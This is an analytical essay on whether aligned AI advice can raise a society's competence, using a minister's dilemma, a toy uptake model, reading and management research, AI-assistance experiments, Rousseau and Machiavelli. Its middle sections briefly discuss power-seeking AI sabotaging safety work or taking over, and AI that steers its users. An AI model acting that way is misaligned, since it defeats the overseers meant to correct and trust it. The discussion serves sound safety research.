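# Does aligned AI presuppose the civilizational competence it is meant to supply?

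## What is the objection, and who makes it?

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In the narrow sense, an AI system is *intent-aligned* if it tries to do what the people directing it want, whether or not that is wise. Such a system can still make mistakes, and it can carry out a foolish instruction extremely well.

Many plans for the arrival of very capable AI put intent alignment first and nearly everything else afterwards. Under these plans, researchers first build systems that do what their users intend, and people then use those systems to work on the remaining problems, including some that humans have made no progress on for centuries. The *circularity objection* is that AI help raises a society's competence only where enough competence already exists to use the help. If that is right, anyone relying on such a plan is assuming the competence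 that the AI was supposed to provide.

In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Michael Dickens (2025) calls the existential problems that AI may bring even if researchers solve alignment *post-alignment problems*. He counts as existential anything that could stop sentient life from realising its potential. His list, which he calls incomplete, includes misuse, malevolent actors, permanent mass unemployment, the welfare of AI systems and moral error. He thinks most of these problems are versions of getting ethics wrong or making some important philosophical mistake.

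*Civilizational competence* is the ability of a society's institutions and leaders to notice large problems, reason about them well and respond in time. In his 2025 essay on "AI for AI safety", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the phrase mostly for competence at handling the alignment problem. He uses "backdrop capacity" for a civilization's general condition, including its wealth, health, quality of institutions, wisdom and habits of reasoning. He expects AI labour to improve this condition in a great many ways if it has time to change the economy before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives. He also notes that AI could degrade it.

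Suppose a minister has to decide whether AI systems should replace the forty thousand officers who assess claims in her country's tax and benefits service. Her AI adviser is honest, has better information than her whole department, and has no aim except to help her. The hard part of the decision is that in fifteen years, with the officers gone, nobody in government will understand the work well enough to check the new system or take the job back.

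She may never ask about year fifteen. She asks how to finish the changeover before the election, and her adviser gives her a superb plan for doing so. The plan may include a paragraph on long-run dependence that she skips, or she may have told the adviser to stick to delivery. Suppose she does ask, and her adviser tells her that the whole scheme is a mistake. The contractor's AI system has told her just as fluently that it isn't, and she has no independent way of knowing which is right. Even if she believes her own adviser, the cabinet may overrule her because the savings come this year and the harm comes under somebody else's government. Or the cabinet may agree with her, but only eighteen months after the last experienced officers took redundancy. Her adviser doesn't malfunction in any of these cases, since it tries to do what she wants and mostly succeeds.

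A natural protest is that the adviser can't have been aligned, since the minister ended up with something she would hate. The most direct answer is a comment on the forum LessWrong about *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could lose influence over economies and governments that no longer depend on human labour and thought. The commenter, whom others in the debate call Steven, set out an argument between his optimistic and pessimistic sides. The optimistic side reasons that people don't want bad things to happen, so they will ask an AI what is coming, hear that it is bad, ask what they can do, and get an answer. The pessimistic side proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": if people lack wisdom, an AI built to satisfy their preferences "will not create new wisdom from thin air".

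Steven takes the pessimist seriously because preferences conflict. The minister wants a state that can govern itself in fifteen years, but she also wants to win the election and not to think too hard about awkward forecasts. No adviser can satisfy all of these preferences. An adviser that obeys her immediate wishes is still following her preferences, even if she ends up unhappy or dead, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that the adviser was misaligned. What she "wants" also depends on which consequences the adviser makes vivid to her.

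Steven considers an obvious repair, which is for developers to build the AI to give extra weight to the preferences people would endorse on reflection. The minister's adviser would then keep raising year fifteen until she dealt with it. He thinks this would be good but that his law would still hold, because the wisdom would come from the developers who chose which preferences should count. He also sees three problems with it. People who are not yet wise decide whether anyone builds or uses such a system. Picking the right preferences is itself a philosophical problem. And an AI designed to make its users wiser is also steering them, which is in tension with corrigibility, the property of leaving humans able to correct a system and stay in charge of it. He offers the optimistic reply that the people who build the most powerful AI may turn out to be unusually wise, but he doesn't say which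 side is right.

Part of the dispute is over the word "alignment". In the comments under *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, one participant points out that it can mean an AI that works out ethics and then behaves ethically, or an AI that does what people want. According to this participant, almost everyone is working on the second kind, and success at that would leave the post-alignment problems unsolved. The circularity objection applies to this second kind. An AI that acted well whatever its users asked for would avoid much of the objection, but it would no longer take direction from them.

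### The argument in numbered form

With its premises written out, the objection runs like this.

1. AI advice improves a society's decisions only to the extent that decision-makers ask for it, believe it when it is right, and act on it.
2. Asking for good advice, recognising it and acting on it are a large part of civilizational competence.
3. Civilizational competence is what societies facing the AI transition lack.
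4. So AI advice will not supply the competence they lack.

The quantity in premise 1 can be called the *uptake* of advice, which is the share of the available good advice that decision-makers ask for, believe and carry out. A better adviser increases the supply of good advice but does not automatically increase its uptake, and the minister did not lack good advice.

The numbered argument is a reconstruction. None of the writers discussed here states all four lines, and several would reject the conclusion, but the pieces appear separately, some of them in the work of optimists. Ben Goldhaber comes close to premise 1 in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*. His hopeful case depends on people turning to AI systems for advice, and on their trust being well placed because the systems use reliable methods for finding out what is true. *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, which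 proposes using AI to make civilization coherent enough not to destroy itself, contains something like premise 3. It assumes that basically nobody wants the world to end, so if people do end it, that will be because they weren't good enough at collective action, steering institutions or working out what is true.

Steven's law comes closest to the conclusion, though he offers it as one position in an argument he leaves unresolved. Premise 2 is the most reconstructed of the four. It turns a complaint about bad leaders into a charge of circularity, because it equates the skill needed to use help with the skill the help was meant to provide.

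The argument is also about advice. Once somebody has decided to run an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws, it does good without having to persuade a minister. Carlsmith's examples include a fair amount of this kind of work, such as better cybersecurity and cheaper tests for new diseases. How far the objection reaches depends heavily on how much of the transition relies on advice, and how much on work that needs only a single decision to start it.

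### The technical version, and why it is a different claim

An older argument about AI and alignment is very similar. Some researchers hope to solve alignment step by step, using today's AI systems to help align slightly more capable ones, and so on. Connor Leahy and co-authors replied in 2024, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes in his notes, that this strategy "has an ordering error". They argue that people need alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively, and that the plan at some point treats alignment as solved without anyone having said how, beyond a hope that unaligned AIs will help.

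That claim is about whether the AI deserves trust, and someone who makes the circularity objection can grant that it does. Even if Leahy and his co-authors got everything they ask for, a system whose good faith is beyond doubt, the minister would still face the same problem.

The two claims also have different remedies. Carlsmith answers the technical worry by looking for what he calls a sweet spot, a range of ability where AI systems could help enormously with safety but could not overpower humanity even if they tried. He isn't sure such a range exists, or that anyone could stay in it for long. If it exists, people can get useful work out of systems they don't fully trust. But it would not help a government that never asks the question.

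Carlsmith's list of worries about using AI for safety shows where the two claims differ. He calls three of them fundamental: people may be unable to judge whether the AI's safety work is good, power-seeking AI systems may sabotage that work, and a system able to help may also be able to take over. If the AI is intent-aligned, the worries about sabotage and takeover go away. The worry about judging the work goes away only partly, since, as Carlsmith says, some evaluation failures have nothing to do with sabotage. A research manager who can't tell a sound alignment result from a merely plausible one is in much the same position as the minister listening to two fluent machines.

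His practical worries still hold almost in full. Institutions may put too little into this use of AI, or the useful systems may arrive with too little time left. He adds in a note that even when AI systems behave as intended, delegating to them could leave people more reliant on them and with a weaker grip on the world. In that case, aligned AI would lower competence, which is worse than failing to raise it.

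### Who holds which version

The people who come nearest to making the objection disagree about where the help gets lost, and they draw different conclusions.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, thinks the first difficulty is noticing the problems. In *The argument from philosophical difficulty* (2019), he considered several ways humanity might handle the philosophical questions involved in directing its own future, from building up a great deal of philosophical knowledge before developing technology further to building an AI that can do philosophy by itself. He found none of them easy. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he argued that leaders are likely to deploy AI while "illegible" problems, the ones they don't understand or don't see as important, remain unsolved. He concluded that making such problems visible matters more than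 working on them directly.

Dai doesn't hold the full circularity objection, though. He ends his list of neglected problems, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, feeling somewhat hopeless about getting all of them across to the people who matter, but then suggests that future AI advisers might understand them. He has said elsewhere that decision-makers wouldn't necessarily think to ask an AI the right strategic questions, or trust the answers by default, which is premise 1 almost word for word. He immediately added that an AI with good strategic judgment could help with that too.

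A commenter replying to Dai's list in November 2025 argued that the failure comes later, because the people building AI could understand the problem perfectly well and still have no incentive to act. The commenter wrote that if the deepest questions in ethics were solved tomorrow and AI companies were handed the answer, they wouldn't take it. The commenter therefore recommended outside pressure (protests, lawsuits, spreading power over AI more widely) instead of better explanations. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes the related complaint that companies are not even carrying out the safety practices they already know about.

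This version fits the numbered argument less neatly than Dai's does. A company that ignores good advice because following it would cost money may be very competent by its own standards. The incompetence, if that is the right word, belongs to the society that leaves the decision to the company. Premise 3 can include this case, since the definition of civilizational competence covers responding in time as well as understanding. But "lacking competence" then refers to two different problems, poor judgment and bad incentives, and an adviser might fix one without fixing the other.

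Dickens points out that solving philosophy is not the same as implementing the correct philosophy. He says moral philosophers are close to agreeing that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues. He ultimately favours a pause in frontier AI development, though he has doubts about whether anyone could achieve one. His example is some evidence against the idea that good answers are what the world lacks, but it is weaker than it might be because philosophers have never had the public standing that a trusted AI adviser could have.

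Another worry is that AI's advice will come too late. Even leaders who ask for it, believe it and act on it might find that the decision had already been made. Optimists share this worry, including Carlsmith and the societal uplift proposal's author, who concedes in the comments that the approach fails if AI progress is very fast. People with this worry tend to favor building the helpful tools early, or slowing AI development when the tools become useful.

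### The optimists

The people on the other side also defend different positions. A philosopher who had moved to full-time work on AI safety gave Dai one of the more detailed hopeful replies, in a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. The philosopher argued that aligned AI will probably be an obedient assistant with no philosophical views of its own to act on. When asked a hard question, it would lay out the possible positions, the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend whole careers working out a small part of this, and they make errors, so later philosophers can't fully rely on even that part. On this view, assistants that worked out the rest accurately would be an enormous help.

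Dai answered that the map grows exponentially and nobody knows how much of it a given problem requires. People who have read the same literature already reach opposite conclusions. If the AI-written literature grows too large for anyone to read in time, many will be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusion for them. The exchange is mostly about premise 1's middle term, whether people can recognise a right answer. The philosopher's map would greatly improve the supply of arguments, but it leaves open who would read it.

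One of Dickens's readers made a shorter case in March 2026, arguing that if these problems are tractable for humans, they should be tractable for human-level AI as well. In a considerable concession, the same reader agreed that it is important to make sure people use the systems for such problems, and counted much of that work as part of "solving the alignment problem". If alignment includes getting institutions to ask their AI systems the right questions, then solving it also solves much of the uptake problem, but only by definition. Under a narrower definition, the uptake problem remains, and no one has been assigned to solve it.

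Others expect aligned AI to help even if nobody is especially wise. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who works on gradual disempowerment, credits Ryan Greenblatt and others with the point that agents aligned to one person or organisation will eventually start working on the problem themselves, on behalf of whoever they serve. This challenges the idea that the minister must think of year fifteen unprompted. How strong the challenge is depends on how much initiative an "aligned" agent is supposed to take, and on whether she lets the agent pursue the matter after raising it.

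Another reply, from the same LessWrong discussion as Steven's, is that not everyone needs to listen to good AI advice. The commenter borrows the argument that people who care little about the long-term future lose influence over it, while those who do care keep theirs. By analogy, people who ignore good AI advice would lose influence to people who take it, and humanity would suffer a one-time loss short of a catastrophe. The commenter acknowledges that if only one person in a hundred listens properly, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold, though those who do listen could help the others get better at it. The argument looks weakest for decisions that a few people make on behalf of everyone, because it then matters a good deal whether those few listen.

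*'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* accepts more of the objection than any of these. It says that adoption could be very difficult in important cases, especially international coordination and democratic oversight, and that the bar for a good enough society might be high. The hope is that societies reach a tipping point, where they have improved enough to see the value of improving further. The proposal doesn't require societies to be competent already, only competent enough to start improving.

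*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contains a more radical way out, which is to let AI make decisions instead of only advising on them. Humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, the argument goes, and an aligned AI could be much better on every count, so refusing to hand decisions over to it might be a grave mistake. A society that handed them over would no longer need to take advice well, but it would still need to choose the right system, at the right moment, and give it the right authority. The people making that choice would be the same ones whose judgment the plan was meant to replace.

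## Is the argument really circular?

According to the circularity objection, AI advice will not supply the competence societies lack. That would follow if societies had no competence at all, because they would then take up no advice. But governments do sometimes ask a good question and act on the answer, as they did when they eradicated smallpox. It is plausible that societies have some competence but too little to get through the AI transition safely. The objection's conclusion doesn't follow from that, because such a society might still manage to take one good piece of advice and be slightly better at taking the next.

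The argument would be strictly circular only if the competence people need to use the advice were the same, in kind and degree, as the competence the advice supplies.

The minister who is deciding whether to replace her benefits officers needs to be able to choose between advisers and persuade the cabinet. Her adviser supplies a different kind of competence, which is knowledge of how automated benefits systems go wrong over fifteen years. Plenty of good ministers know little about the systems they run. Sometimes the minister does need the same kind of competence that her adviser supplies. If she is a poor judge of evidence, she needs some judgment to tell whether her adviser's lessons in weighing evidence are any good. But a little judgment may be enough to benefit from the lessons, and they may give her a lot more.

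Premise 2 of the numbered argument, which counts using advice well as a large part of competence, concerns the kind of competence involved. None of the argument's four lines specifies how much competence is involved, so the argument isn't strictly circular.

Plato discussed an argument of the same form. In a passage Haslanger quotes in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, Meno asks Socrates how he will look for the definition of virtue when he does not know "at all" what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma: nobody can search for what he knows, since he has no need to, or for what he doesn't know, since he doesn't know what to look for. Socrates leaves out the words "at all", so his dilemma treats knowledge as all or nothing. On one reading of Plato's reply, people can inquire using true beliefs that fall short of knowledge. The minister may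 have no theory of institutional decay and still suspect, correctly, that something will go wrong once the last officers have left, which is enough for her to ask. But Meno's questions are about inquiring and recognising the answer, not acting on it, so even a complete reply to them would not solve her problem with the cabinet.

### A poor reader with a book

A more everyday example supports the same reply. Somebody who reads badly can improve by reading a book. She has to read well enough to get something out of the first page, and then the second page is a little easier.

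Wang, O'Reilly and Sutherland (2024), in *Replicating Decoding Threshold in ReadBasix®*, describe a theory of how this works. In what reading researchers call self-teaching, a child sounds out a word she has never seen in print, recognises it from speech, and so connects its spelling with its sound and meaning. But the theory also gives the objector a reply. A child who can hardly decode, or turn letters into sounds, rarely gets as far as recognising the word, so self-teaching seems to need a minimum of decoding skill before it can start.

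Wang and colleagues looked for that minimum in the scores of 167,403 American students and put it at about 225 on a decoding test with a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 25. Above that score, each extra point of decoding was associated with about 0.7 more points of reading comprehension. Below it, comprehension was low whatever the decoding score. Among 17,133 students tested in more than one year, comprehension rose by 3.4 points a year for those above the threshold and by 1.2 points for those below.

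They also timed students on single words. Stronger decoders spent longer on nonsense words (5.8 seconds) than on misspellings that sound like real words (4.9 seconds), presumably because they kept trying other pronunciations. Weaker decoders spent 6.0 seconds on both kinds. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that weak decoders skip the extra attempts they would learn from. A minister who can't follow a technical dispute between two advisers might likewise stop trying, and so never get better at following one.

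This is decent evidence that some skills are hard to build from a very low start, but weaker evidence of a sharp cut-off. The statistical model forced the line below the threshold to be flat. That model fitted the scores better than a single straight line, but a curve that starts shallow and gradually steepens might have fitted just as well. The results are also associations, so something else, such as disrupted schooling, could hold back both decoding and comprehension.

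Other reading research leaves the same doubt about how sharp the threshold is. Reading Rockets, a literacy website, summarises an earlier study in which students below the threshold, who were 38% of the fifth-graders in the sample, made no progress in comprehension over three years. The later figure of 1.2 points a year is low but not zero. ROAR's *The Decoding Threshold*, which draws on repeated tests of 1,552 students, shows faster growth above a threshold but doesn't show that growth stops below it. For reading speed, *Modeling developmental changes in print tuning in a transparent alphabetic orthography* used a cut-off of 80% accuracy rather than the 70% that earlier Danish and German work had suggested, partly because 80% is customary in teaching. Its researchers also expected some improvement below the cut-off.

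A child below the threshold can also learn from a teacher instead of the book. Listening to a teacher takes a different kind of competence from reading, so the child can get help without already having the skill she wants. An AI adviser is more like a teacher than a book. It can notice what the minister has misunderstood, try another explanation, and bring up year fifteen when she hasn't, but only if she lets it.

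Organisations can also fail to learn because they know too little to begin with. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what people in the firm already know about the field. If a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field, its staff may no longer understand the signals that would show them what they are missing. They then see no reason to invest, and catching up becomes more expensive. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout", and they point out the irony that a firm must already have some absorptive capacity to value it properly.

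They think buying expertise helps only up to a point, because much of the relevant knowledge is about the firm's own routines and problems. One well-informed employee isn't enough either if her colleagues can't understand what she tells them.

Lockout is about the closest the management literature comes to the circularity objection. But it is the extreme case in Cohen and Levinthal's account, and it depends on how hard the outside knowledge is to absorb. They argue that where people can absorb it without special expertise, a firm's own research adds nothing to its absorptive capacity. So an adviser that could explain a forecast in terms the minister's staff already understood would make lockout less likely, though it would help less if the staff didn't think the forecast was worth hearing.

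People writing about AI and wisdom have reached similar views with less evidence. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong imagines groups of people and AI systems rapidly making one another wiser. He thinks they would probably need some minimum of wisdom to begin, because wiser people are better at telling wise advice from unwise. But he suspects the minimum is fairly low, and that it has more to do with people not being too ideological to escape a bad pattern of thought. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the AI transition, raises a more pessimistic possibility that if people start out bad enough at working out what is true, it won't be clear to them which methods would make them better.

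These claims all describe a threshold rather than a strict circle. A strict circle would stop everybody, just as there would be no readers if learning to read required already being able to read. A threshold stops only those who start below it, so its height matters a great deal.

### Three stages, multiplied

Uptake is a product of three smaller shares:

uptake = asking × believing × acting

Asking is the share of the available good advice that decision-makers request. Believing is the share of the requested advice that they accept, and acting is the share of the accepted advice that they carry out. Because each share is measured only on the advice left from the previous stage, multiplying the three gives the share of available good advice that decision-makers carry out, without assuming that the stages are independent.

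If a government scores 0.5 at every stage, its uptake is 0.125, so it loses seven-eighths of the good advice available to it. A government that scores 0.9 on asking, 0.9 on believing and 0.1 on acting does worse, at 0.081. Doubling its score on acting to 0.2 would double its uptake to 0.162. Becoming perfect at asking would raise its uptake only to 0.09, because it already scores 0.9 there.

A commenter under Forethought's article *AI for epistemics* similarly treats good collective understanding as something like the product of how much people try to understand and how able they are to do so. The commenter suspects that most of the work needed is in getting more people to try. If so, building a cleverer adviser mostly improves ability, the factor that needs less work. The participant in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* who expected AI companies to refuse a finished solution to ethics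 was in effect setting acting near zero, which would keep the product near zero however good the solution was.

The product matters for the circularity objection because low competence could reduce all three shares at once. If asking, believing and acting are each proportional to a society's competence, a society half as competent as its neighbour has an eighth of its neighbour's uptake. The societies that most need advice would then take up much less of it, and a weak society might decline faster than advice could help it recover.

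### A toy model

The model below is an illustration. Its numbers are not estimates of anything.

Let *c* be a society's competence, between 0 and 1. In each round it changes by

*g* · *u*(*c*) · (1 − *c*) − *d* · *c*

Here *u*(*c*) is uptake, which may depend on competence, and *g* is the gain from advice that people take up. The factor (1 − *c*) makes gains smaller as competence approaches its maximum. The last term is the competence a society loses as its problems get harder. With *d* at 0.1, a society without advice loses a tenth of its competence every round.

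The simplest way for uptake to depend on competence is *u* = *c*. With *g* = 1, competence then changes by *c* × (1 − *c* − 0.1) each round, which is positive for any competence between 0 and 0.9. A society starting at 0.05 gains 0.0475 and loses 0.005, so it nearly doubles its competence in one round. From any positive start, competence settles at 0.9.

This case shows that the numbered argument isn't valid as it stands. Advice helps only as far as people take it up, uptake is identical to competence, and the society starts with very little competence. All the premises hold unless they are read to mean that the society has no competence at all, yet advice supplies the missing competence. The strict circle holds only for a society that starts at exactly zero, because it stays there.

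Now suppose that all three stages depend on competence, so that *u* = *c*³. Competence holds steady where gain equals loss:

*g* · *c*³ · (1 − *c*) = *d* · *c*

Dividing both sides by *g* · *c* gives

*c*²(1 − *c*) = *d*/*g*

The left-hand side is zero when *c* is 0, rises to a peak of 4/27 (about 0.148) when *c* is two-thirds, and falls back to zero when *c* is 1. Competence grows when the left-hand side exceeds *d*/*g* and shrinks when it is smaller. With *g* = 1 the ratio is 0.1, and the two sides are equal when *c* is near 0.41 and near 0.87. The lower value is a *competence threshold*. A society that starts below it declines despite the advice, and one that starts above it moves toward the upper value. At 0.40 a society gains 0.0384 and loses 0.04, so it declines. At 0.45 it gains about 0.050 and loses 0.045, so it improves, even though an observer could hardly tell the two societies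 apart at the start.

A better adviser lowers the threshold, to about 0.26 when *g* = 2. If *g* is below 0.675, *d*/*g* is higher than the top of the hump, and competence declines from every starting point.

| Uptake | *g* | Threshold | Level reached from above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | 1 | none above zero | 0.90 |
| *c*² | 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| *c*³ | 1 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| *c*³ | 2 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
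| *c*³ | below 0.675 | always declines | – |
| 0.02 + 0.98*c*³ | 1 | none | 0.87 |

The threshold depends only on the ratio *d*/*g*. If more capable AI doubles both the value of good advice and the rate at which the world's problems accumulate, the threshold stays the same. Improving the adviser also has diminishing returns. When *d*/*g* is small, the threshold is close to the square root of *d*/*g*, so halving the threshold takes about four times the gain, and no finite gain brings it to zero.

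In this model, removing one stage's dependence on competence lowers the threshold much more than making the advice twice as good. If an adequate adviser always raises the important question itself, and people always hear it out, asking equals 1 and uptake becomes *c*². The threshold then drops from 0.41 to 0.11, with no improvement in the quality of the advice.

The last row of the table counts most against the objection. It adds a floor of 0.02, so about two in every hundred pieces of good advice get through however incompetent the society is. Perhaps a few officials are sensible, or some advice is too obvious to miss. With these values, the floor is just enough to remove the threshold. But growth becomes extremely slow when competence is around a quarter, and a society that is short of time could still fail there. So whether there is a trap can depend on whether weak readers make slow progress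 or none, which was the point in dispute.

### What shape does uptake really have?

The same equation gives a trap or steady growth depending on how steeply uptake falls as competence falls, and on how competent the society is at the start. These are empirical questions that logic can't settle. Anyone who makes the circularity objection implicitly claims that uptake falls steeply and that present institutions are below the threshold for growth. An optimist who answers that a little competence is enough to get going is claiming that uptake falls gradually, or that the starting level is high enough.

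*AI for epistemics* describes much the same pattern in words. Better reasoning tools make it easier to recognise what would improve one's reasoning further, and worse tools make it harder, so early steps in either direction could compound. The article's examples are the Scientific Revolution for improvement and, for decline, cults that get members to cut off doubting relatives. According to the article, self-correcting forces should eventually stop both processes. That would leave something like the model's two resting points. The examples make it plausible that reasoning reinforces itself, but they don't show where a threshold would be or whether most societies are near one.

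Experiments with AI assistants give some evidence on how individuals' uptake varies with competence, and it partly contradicts the steep curve. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. The more educated participants outscored the less educated by 0.548 standard deviations without the assistant and by 0.139 with it. The assistant raised scores by about 1.24 standard deviations for the less educated and 0.83 for the more educated. This result would be very surprising if uptake always fell with the cube of competence.

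But the experiment mostly tested one of the three stages, judging and using the assistant's output, and the task needed no outside knowledge. Participants received the problem in an email from a fictional boss, so they didn't have to notice it. To act on the answer, they only had to write a reply. Nobody could overrule them, and they were paid for doing it well. The result suggests that uptake can be shallow when somebody else has supplied the question and removed the obstacles to acting.

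The same experiment also bears on the model's assumption that advice leaves people more competent for the next round. Right after the main task, everyone answered follow-up questions without the assistant. Less educated participants who had used it scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, a modest gain compared with the 1.24 they had gained while using it. The tests were different, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, *g* should include only the part of the benefit that makes people better at using advice later, which could be much smaller than the immediate benefit. Among heavy users of the assistant, those who had also worked hard on the problem themselves did much better in the follow-up.

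In other settings, the gains from AI are distributed differently. Cruces and colleagues review several workplace studies in which weaker or less experienced workers gained most, including one of 5,172 customer-support agents. They also cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced developers, and one of a university debating competition in which stronger debaters gained more.

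How people receive the help may explain some of this. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) contrasts AI that assists workers moment by moment, which tends to narrow skill gaps, with AI that does the routine work and passes the hard cases to people. In a field experiment with 40 sales agents, a chatbot filtered out uninterested customers. Skilled agents made good use of the remaining conversations, while less skilled agents slowed down. Governments could easily end up with the second arrangement. If AI systems handle everything routine, ministers will be left with only the decisions that nobody could make routine, where their own judgment matters most.

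All this evidence is about individuals doing jobs. It is harder to tell whether institutions have a threshold. The closest real case is probably foreign aid, where there is a long-running debate over whether it works only in well-governed countries.

### Harmful advice, uneven actors and bad incentives

The model assumes that advice either helps or goes unused, but some entrepreneurs in Kenya seem to have followed advice that made them worse off. Columbia Business School's *AI widening gap between high and low performers* describes an experiment that gave 640 entrepreneurs either a business assistant built on GPT-4, a model from 2023, or standard training guides. The assistant had no clear effect on average. But it made businesses that were already doing badly do nearly 10% worse, while strong ones appeared to do over 15% better. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*,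 Nicholas Otis and colleagues, who ran the experiment, conclude that the two groups differed in which advice they chose and carried out, not in what they asked or what advice they got. The weaker entrepreneurs were more likely to follow generic tips, such as cutting prices or advertising more.

This can happen without anyone building a malicious adviser. Advice to cut prices is good for some shops and ruinous for others. Newer systems may be better at fitting advice to the case, but this sort of harm changes the model's behaviour a good deal. The most favourable version, where uptake equals competence, had no threshold. Subtracting 0.2 × (1 − *c*) for bad advice that people follow when they can't tell it from good advice creates one at about 0.19 when *g* = 1. If *g* multiplies the harm as well as the benefit, a more powerful adviser won't remove the threshold, which never falls below one-sixth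 however large *g* becomes.

A single value of *g* also covers every subject, but another commenter under *AI for epistemics* argues that AI has been advancing much faster in fields where feedback is quick and easy to get, such as mathematics and coding, than in philosophy or long-range strategy. If that continues, AI advice will be most valuable in the fields with quick feedback, where the circularity objection matters least.

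It also matters whose competence *c* measures. Take two governments, one at 0.2 and one at 0.8, with uptake equal to *c*³ and *g* = 1. Their average is 0.5, which is above the threshold, so a model of the average predicts improvement. Modeled separately, the stronger government improves and the weaker one declines. That may be fine if the stronger one can solve the problem alone or the weaker one copies it, but not if the solution is a treaty that both must sign. *AI for epistemics* leaves open which groups have to reason well for things to go well, and the answer probably varies by problem.

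Interaction between the actors can also help. Goldhaber's hopeful scenario depends on rival powers knowing that they are all considering the same strategic advice, which makes each less afraid of what the others will do. A government might then take more of the advice because its rival did, without having become more competent itself. Forethought's 2024 piece argues that AI companies, governments and opposition parties may need access to strong AI advice at about the same time so that they can check one another. But the additional people may be no better suited to the task on average. When a commenter proposed spreading power over AI more widely, Dai asked whether the average person was any more likely than the head of an AI lab to care about the foundations of ethics.

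Finally, a stage can fail because of bad incentives, as when the minister's cabinet puts this year's savings first. Forethought's piece argues that political and self-serving incentives already distort people's beliefs and won't automatically go away as the tools improve, so they affect believing as well as acting. In the model, this means part of uptake doesn't rise with competence. If acting stays at 0.1 whatever the level of competence, and asking and believing each equal *c*, competence declines from every starting point unless *g* is at least 4. Raising acting from 0.1 to 0.2 would halve that requirement, but this might require changing who pays for the decision rather than giving better advice about it.

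## How has the same puzzle played out in politics and foreign aid?

Long before AI, people wondered how a badly governed society could come to govern itself well, when it seemed to need good government to make the change. Rousseau and Machiavelli both made arguments that closely resemble the circularity objection. Economists took up a version of the question after the Second World War, when rich countries began sending money and experts to poor ones, and only their version has much data behind it.

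Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), asked how a people could adopt good laws if it had never lived under any. Good laws require continual sacrifices, and people who have never had the benefits find them hard to imagine. He wrote that "the effect would have to become the cause", because to vote for such laws, people would already need the public spirit that the laws are supposed to create.

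Rousseau's solution is a lawgiver. Ideally, this would be an intelligence that understands human passions without feeling them, and that is willing to work for our happiness even though its own doesn't depend on it. That description fits a perfect AI adviser quite well, but Rousseau had to rely on people, such as the foreigners whom Greek cities asked to write their laws. His lawgiver drafts the laws, but only a free vote of the people can enact them. A lawgiver who also ruled would end up writing laws to suit himself. Rousseau points out that Lycurgus gave up his throne before he gave Sparta its laws.

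So the lawgiver can't use force. He can't use argument either, because his reasons are too general and too remote from people's immediate interests for them to follow. In Rousseau's solution, the lawgiver tells people the laws come from the gods, and they freely obey what they don't understand.

Attributing the laws to the gods gets them passed, but it leaves people with no good way to recognise a real lawgiver. Rousseau admits that any fraud can carve stone tablets, bribe an oracle or train a bird to whisper in his ear. He replies that a fraud's work soon collapses while wise laws last for centuries, but that is little help to people who have to choose between two prophets now. The method is also deceptive, so an adviser who had to be honest with the minister about why she should keep her benefits officers couldn't use it.

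Rousseau thought timing mattered as well. He held that a people must reach a threshold of maturity before it is ready for laws, and that a reformer who starts too early spoils the work, as he believed Peter the Great had done in Russia. He also thought that old peoples with settled habits were usually beyond reform. He conceded that maturity is hard to recognise, and his own judgment of it may have been poor, since in the same passage he wrongly predicted that the Tartars would conquer Russia and then the rest of Europe.

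Some 250 years before him, Machiavelli came to a harsher conclusion about individual rulers. In *The Prince*, he tells a ruler to choose a few wise counsellors, question them about everything, let them answer freely, and then make up his own mind. But he adds that "a prince who is not wise himself will never take good advice", and calls this a rule without exceptions. Several counsellors will disagree, each thinking of his own interests, and an unwise prince can neither reconcile their advice nor recognise their motives. Machiavelli then does allow an exception for a prince who happens to leave everything to a single very prudent man. That prince may be well governed, but not for long, because the prudent man will soon take his state.

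Disloyalty does most of the work in this argument. The counsellors serve themselves, and so, in the end, does the prudent governor. An intent-aligned AI system would do neither, which makes it an adviser that Machiavelli didn't think could exist, and a foolish prince could apparently rely on it completely and keep his throne. (Whether a society should give AI that much authority is another matter.)

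The prince would still have to know which adviser was loyal, since the others would claim to be loyal too. Loyal advisers can also disagree. If the minister and the finance minister each have an AI system that faithfully serves its user, the systems may give conflicting advice because the two ministers want opposite things, and somebody in the cabinet has to settle it. Machiavelli's evidence is thin, though. His one detailed example is the emperor Maximilian, who told nobody his plans and dropped them as soon as the people around him objected. This illustrates failing to ask for advice well, but it doesn't show that a foolish ruler who asks will be badly advised.

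### The aid paradox

The economist Peter Bauer applied the same reasoning to foreign aid in *Foreign Aid Hasn't Worked…And It Never Will*, which Reason magazine adapted from a 1974 essay. He argued that economic progress depends mainly on people's abilities and attitudes and on their social and political institutions. If these are good, local savers and foreign lenders will supply the capital, as they did in Hong Kong and Malaysia, but gifts won't make up for bad ones. He concluded that a society that can't develop without gifts is very unlikely to develop with them.

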